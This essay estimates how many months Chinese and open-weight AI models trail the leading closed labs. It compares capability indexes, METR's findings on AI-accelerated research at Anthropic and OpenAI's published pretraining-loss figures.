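Suppose the leaders gain 15 points a year on some scale, and a follower improves at the same pace, six months behind. The leaders then double their pace to 30 points a year, while the follower stays at 15.

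| Months after the speed-up | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 15 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 22.5 | 9 months | 18 months |

For the first six months, the backward-looking lag stays the same because the follower is still passing levels that the frontier reached before it sped up. The forward-looking lag doubles over the same period. A follower can therefore fall much further behind before the usual measure, the backward-looking lag, increases.

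Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two older frontier models. The lag is shorter if counted from the stronger model's release than from the weaker one's. Analysts can also fit smooth curves to both sides' results and measure the distance between the curves. scaling01 prefers curves because they show whether the gap is growing, but they can hide a sudden change in pace.

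### How the two main indexes work

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis is a weighted average:

index = weight 1 × score on test 1 + weight 2 × score on test 2 + …

Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its index and their weights. In July 2026, tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of the total. Ten extra points on an easy test count as much as ten extra points on a hard test with the same weight. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

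The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

A test's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%. Its slope measures how sharply the test separates models of similar ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores.

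On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 should score 73%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, they should score 95% and 98%. The harder test distinguishes the models much more clearly, and the ECI accounts for this. It can also rate a model that has taken only some of the tests. But it gives each model a single ability score, which poorly describes a model that is good at programming and weak at mathematics.

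### Kimi K3 on both indexes

K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic had released those models 49 and 37 days before K3's announcement, so the backward-looking lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of 1.5. Curves fitted to American and Chinese models gave a lag of 2.9 months.

K3 did worse on the ECI, where scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from early results on mathematics, science, factual knowledge, chess puzzles and several agent tasks. This put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months on the fitted curves. The score's 90% interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to about two months of progress if eight points are worth about four months, as Epoch AI's averages for 2026 suggest.

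scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by projecting when a Chinese lab would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected customers on 7 April and which had an estimated ECI of 161. On their own trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview's release. On the slower trend for Chinese models as a whole, a Chinese lab would reach it in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai.

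Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an index other than the ECI when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. Fable 5.1 succeeded Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 was close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. If the two scales agree, Moonshot took about seven months to match Mythos Preview. But they may not agree, since K3 looked better on Artificial Analysis' tests than on the ECI.

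### Other estimates

Raschka measured the lag using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the company published the open-weight model's parameters. By this method, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

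Nathan Lambert estimates that open-weight models are three to five months behind the frontier. He wrote that K3 would bring them closer to it than at any time since DeepSeek's R1.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each "era". GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 passed it about 17 months later. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead for 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5, which they count as the first reliable agent, kept its lead for 4.8 months, and GPT-5.2 kept its lead for 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. All of these lags have already ended, so none is a forecast. But three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the leaders had released better models by the time the followers caught up.

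Governments have concentrated on hacking, where the lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The models that beat it included Opus 4.8, which anyone could use.

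Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks, which each model could attempt five times, and simulated company networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In the network attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

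In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a similar gap for a newer model, GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a visual test that involved assembling IKEA furniture.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>).

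| Source | Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, at announcement | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at publication of parameters | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, at announcement | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Raschka | Ergo, 3 December | Progress Index | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
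| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, which counts from the release of GPT-4o. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, it scored well below GPT-4o and only just above GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then 17 months old. In July 2026, K3 led the world in designing web pages, but on hard mathematics problems it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's lag will therefore be shorter on an index weighted towards programming than on one weighted towards mathematics.

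Followers also tend to do best on public tests. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely resemble the test. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. K3 also tied with Fable 5 on one command-line test, but its score fell sharply on a harder version. The longest lags in the table are in hacking, which Moonshot left out of its launch results. Hacking could be a real weakness of Chinese models, or one that their developers have had less reason to fix.

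Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the dates they use. Moonshot published K3's parameters 11 days after announcing the model, so Raschka's count for K3 starts 11 days later than scaling01's. A lag also grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 to 93 days in November, even though the model got no worse. Estimates made just after a major Chinese release therefore make Chinese labs look closest to the frontier.

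In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were roughly three to five months behind in general ability. The lag was probably longer in hacking and hard mathematics, and shorter in everyday programming.

### Models the leading labs keep to themselves

All these estimates count from release dates, but a lab can start using a model as soon as training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected customers did. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos.

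A fairer comparison would use the dates when each lab first had its model:

true lag = public lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay

If a leading lab waits four months to release a finished model and a follower waits one, a four-month gap between their releases means the follower is actually seven months behind. Moonshot has not said how long K3 was ready before its announcement, so outsiders can't calculate its true lag accurately. scaling01 guesses that the leaders' longer safety testing adds about a month to the lag.

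Unreleased models affect the forward-looking lag even more, because they raise the level the follower has to reach. When K3 appeared with an ECI of about 155.5, Anthropic's staff had been using a model estimated at 161 for almost five months, and they may have had better ones by then. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much further a follower has to go after matching the best public model.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

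METR has seen some of these private models' results. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

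METR's published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do.

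METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

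The public data allow less dramatic readings. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well.

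nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suspects that Anthropic was late to an older speed-up. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each lab sped up once. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes, the acceleration is a single step that followers can copy, as DeepSeek did with R1. This theory fits the public scores well, but it conflicts with METR's judgement about the cause, which rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

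### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's base models predict text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

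Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

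*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is high in large part because the earlier period was so slow. The first line falls by about 0.07 over a little more than three years, less than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, so OpenAI made little visible progress in pretraining for most of that time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the drop was a delayed gain that OpenAI can't repeat every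 year.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted the same limitation.

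In December METR noted that the sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The leaders' better base models may therefore not have widened the capability gap much yet, but they give OpenAI and Anthropic a stronger starting point for future post-training.

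### How AI-assisted research could widen the gap

Until recently, a follower short of chips could at least hire researchers about as good as the leaders', as DeepSeek did. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, a lab's research labour will also depend on how many chips it has, and followers will lose this advantage.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

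rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

A follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would make discoveries at √0.1, or 32%, of the leader's rate. If AI did all the research and each lab's AI labour were proportional to its compute, the follower would have a tenth of the leader's research labour and compute, and its rate would fall to 10%. It would probably fall further, because the leader's AI researchers would also be better.

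The same model shows how much AI must already be helping if METR is right. Because progress also comes from training compute, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace without extra compute. With experiment compute unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

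Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a lower bound by another method. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and AI agents often write more code than necessary.

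Secrecy would make the effect on followers worse. The earlier example of training costs assumed that followers get the same algorithms as the leaders. But a discovery that a lab's AI makes and uses internally may take longer to reach them, and Anthropic's redactions show that it wants to slow the spread of such discoveries.

### Reasons to doubt a runaway lead

METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to broader real-world work. METR also found, according to Bot Mutiny, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon.

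An AI assistant that needs supervision can still speed up a researcher by writing code, running experiments and finding errors, so the need for supervision doesn't contradict METR's estimate of the overall pace. Human judgement would still be scarce, and follower labs would keep some of the benefit of having good people.

Followers can use capable models too. Moonshot's K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Researchers need new kernels to test new designs at full speed, so Moonshot has good help with one of the most laborious parts of its work. A lab whose model is five months behind gets roughly the help the leaders had five months earlier, if it has the chips to run enough copies. Its research would then also speed up, but later than the leaders' research.

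Followers can also improve without larger pretraining runs. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their ECI still rose 52% as fast as that of the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of recent open-weight progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, mostly post-training. A lab that can't enlarge its base model would still progress only about half as fast, and reinforcement learning also needs chips.

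### Has the lag grown since 2025?

If the frontier sped up in October 2025, the backward-looking lag has had time to respond. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, or about 7 ECI points, at the end of that month. Suppose the frontier then moved *g* times as fast as before while followers kept their old pace. After *t* months, the followers would be where the frontier had been after (*t* − 3) ÷ *g* months, so:

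lag = *t* − (*t* − 3) ÷ *g*

The table uses METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, and its figure for Anthropic alone, 1.9. All lags are in months.

| Date | Expected lag if *g* = 1.4 | Expected lag if *g* = 1.9 | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 (ECI average, January to May) |
| 16 July 2026 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.4–5.3 (Kimi K3 on the ECI) |
| 3 December 2026 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 3.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index) |

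The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the leaders had sped up and the followers had not. The December lag is far too short to fit that pattern, but it comes from an index on which K3 had also looked closer to the frontier. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would be a better test. A lag near three months on the ECI would mean that Chinese labs had matched most of the leaders' acceleration.

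Other comparisons disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but warned that they had yet to match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI.

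In Raschka's scores, the distance may be growing in points even where it looks stable in months. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of Ergo and 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The frontier took about three months to move from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's, and at most three more to gain the next 31 points. This is weak evidence, because a single strong release can produce such a jump and a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

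The backward-looking lag in general ability has probably grown by a month or two since late 2025, and the forward-looking lag by more. Evidence for a much larger increase comes mainly from data that Anthropic has not allowed METR to publish. The timing of Chinese releases may matter more over the next year. If Moonshot's next major model slips to July 2027, as the company's estimate of its delay implies, and no other follower or interim update beats K3.1 Pro before then, the lag on Raschka's measure will reach ten months.
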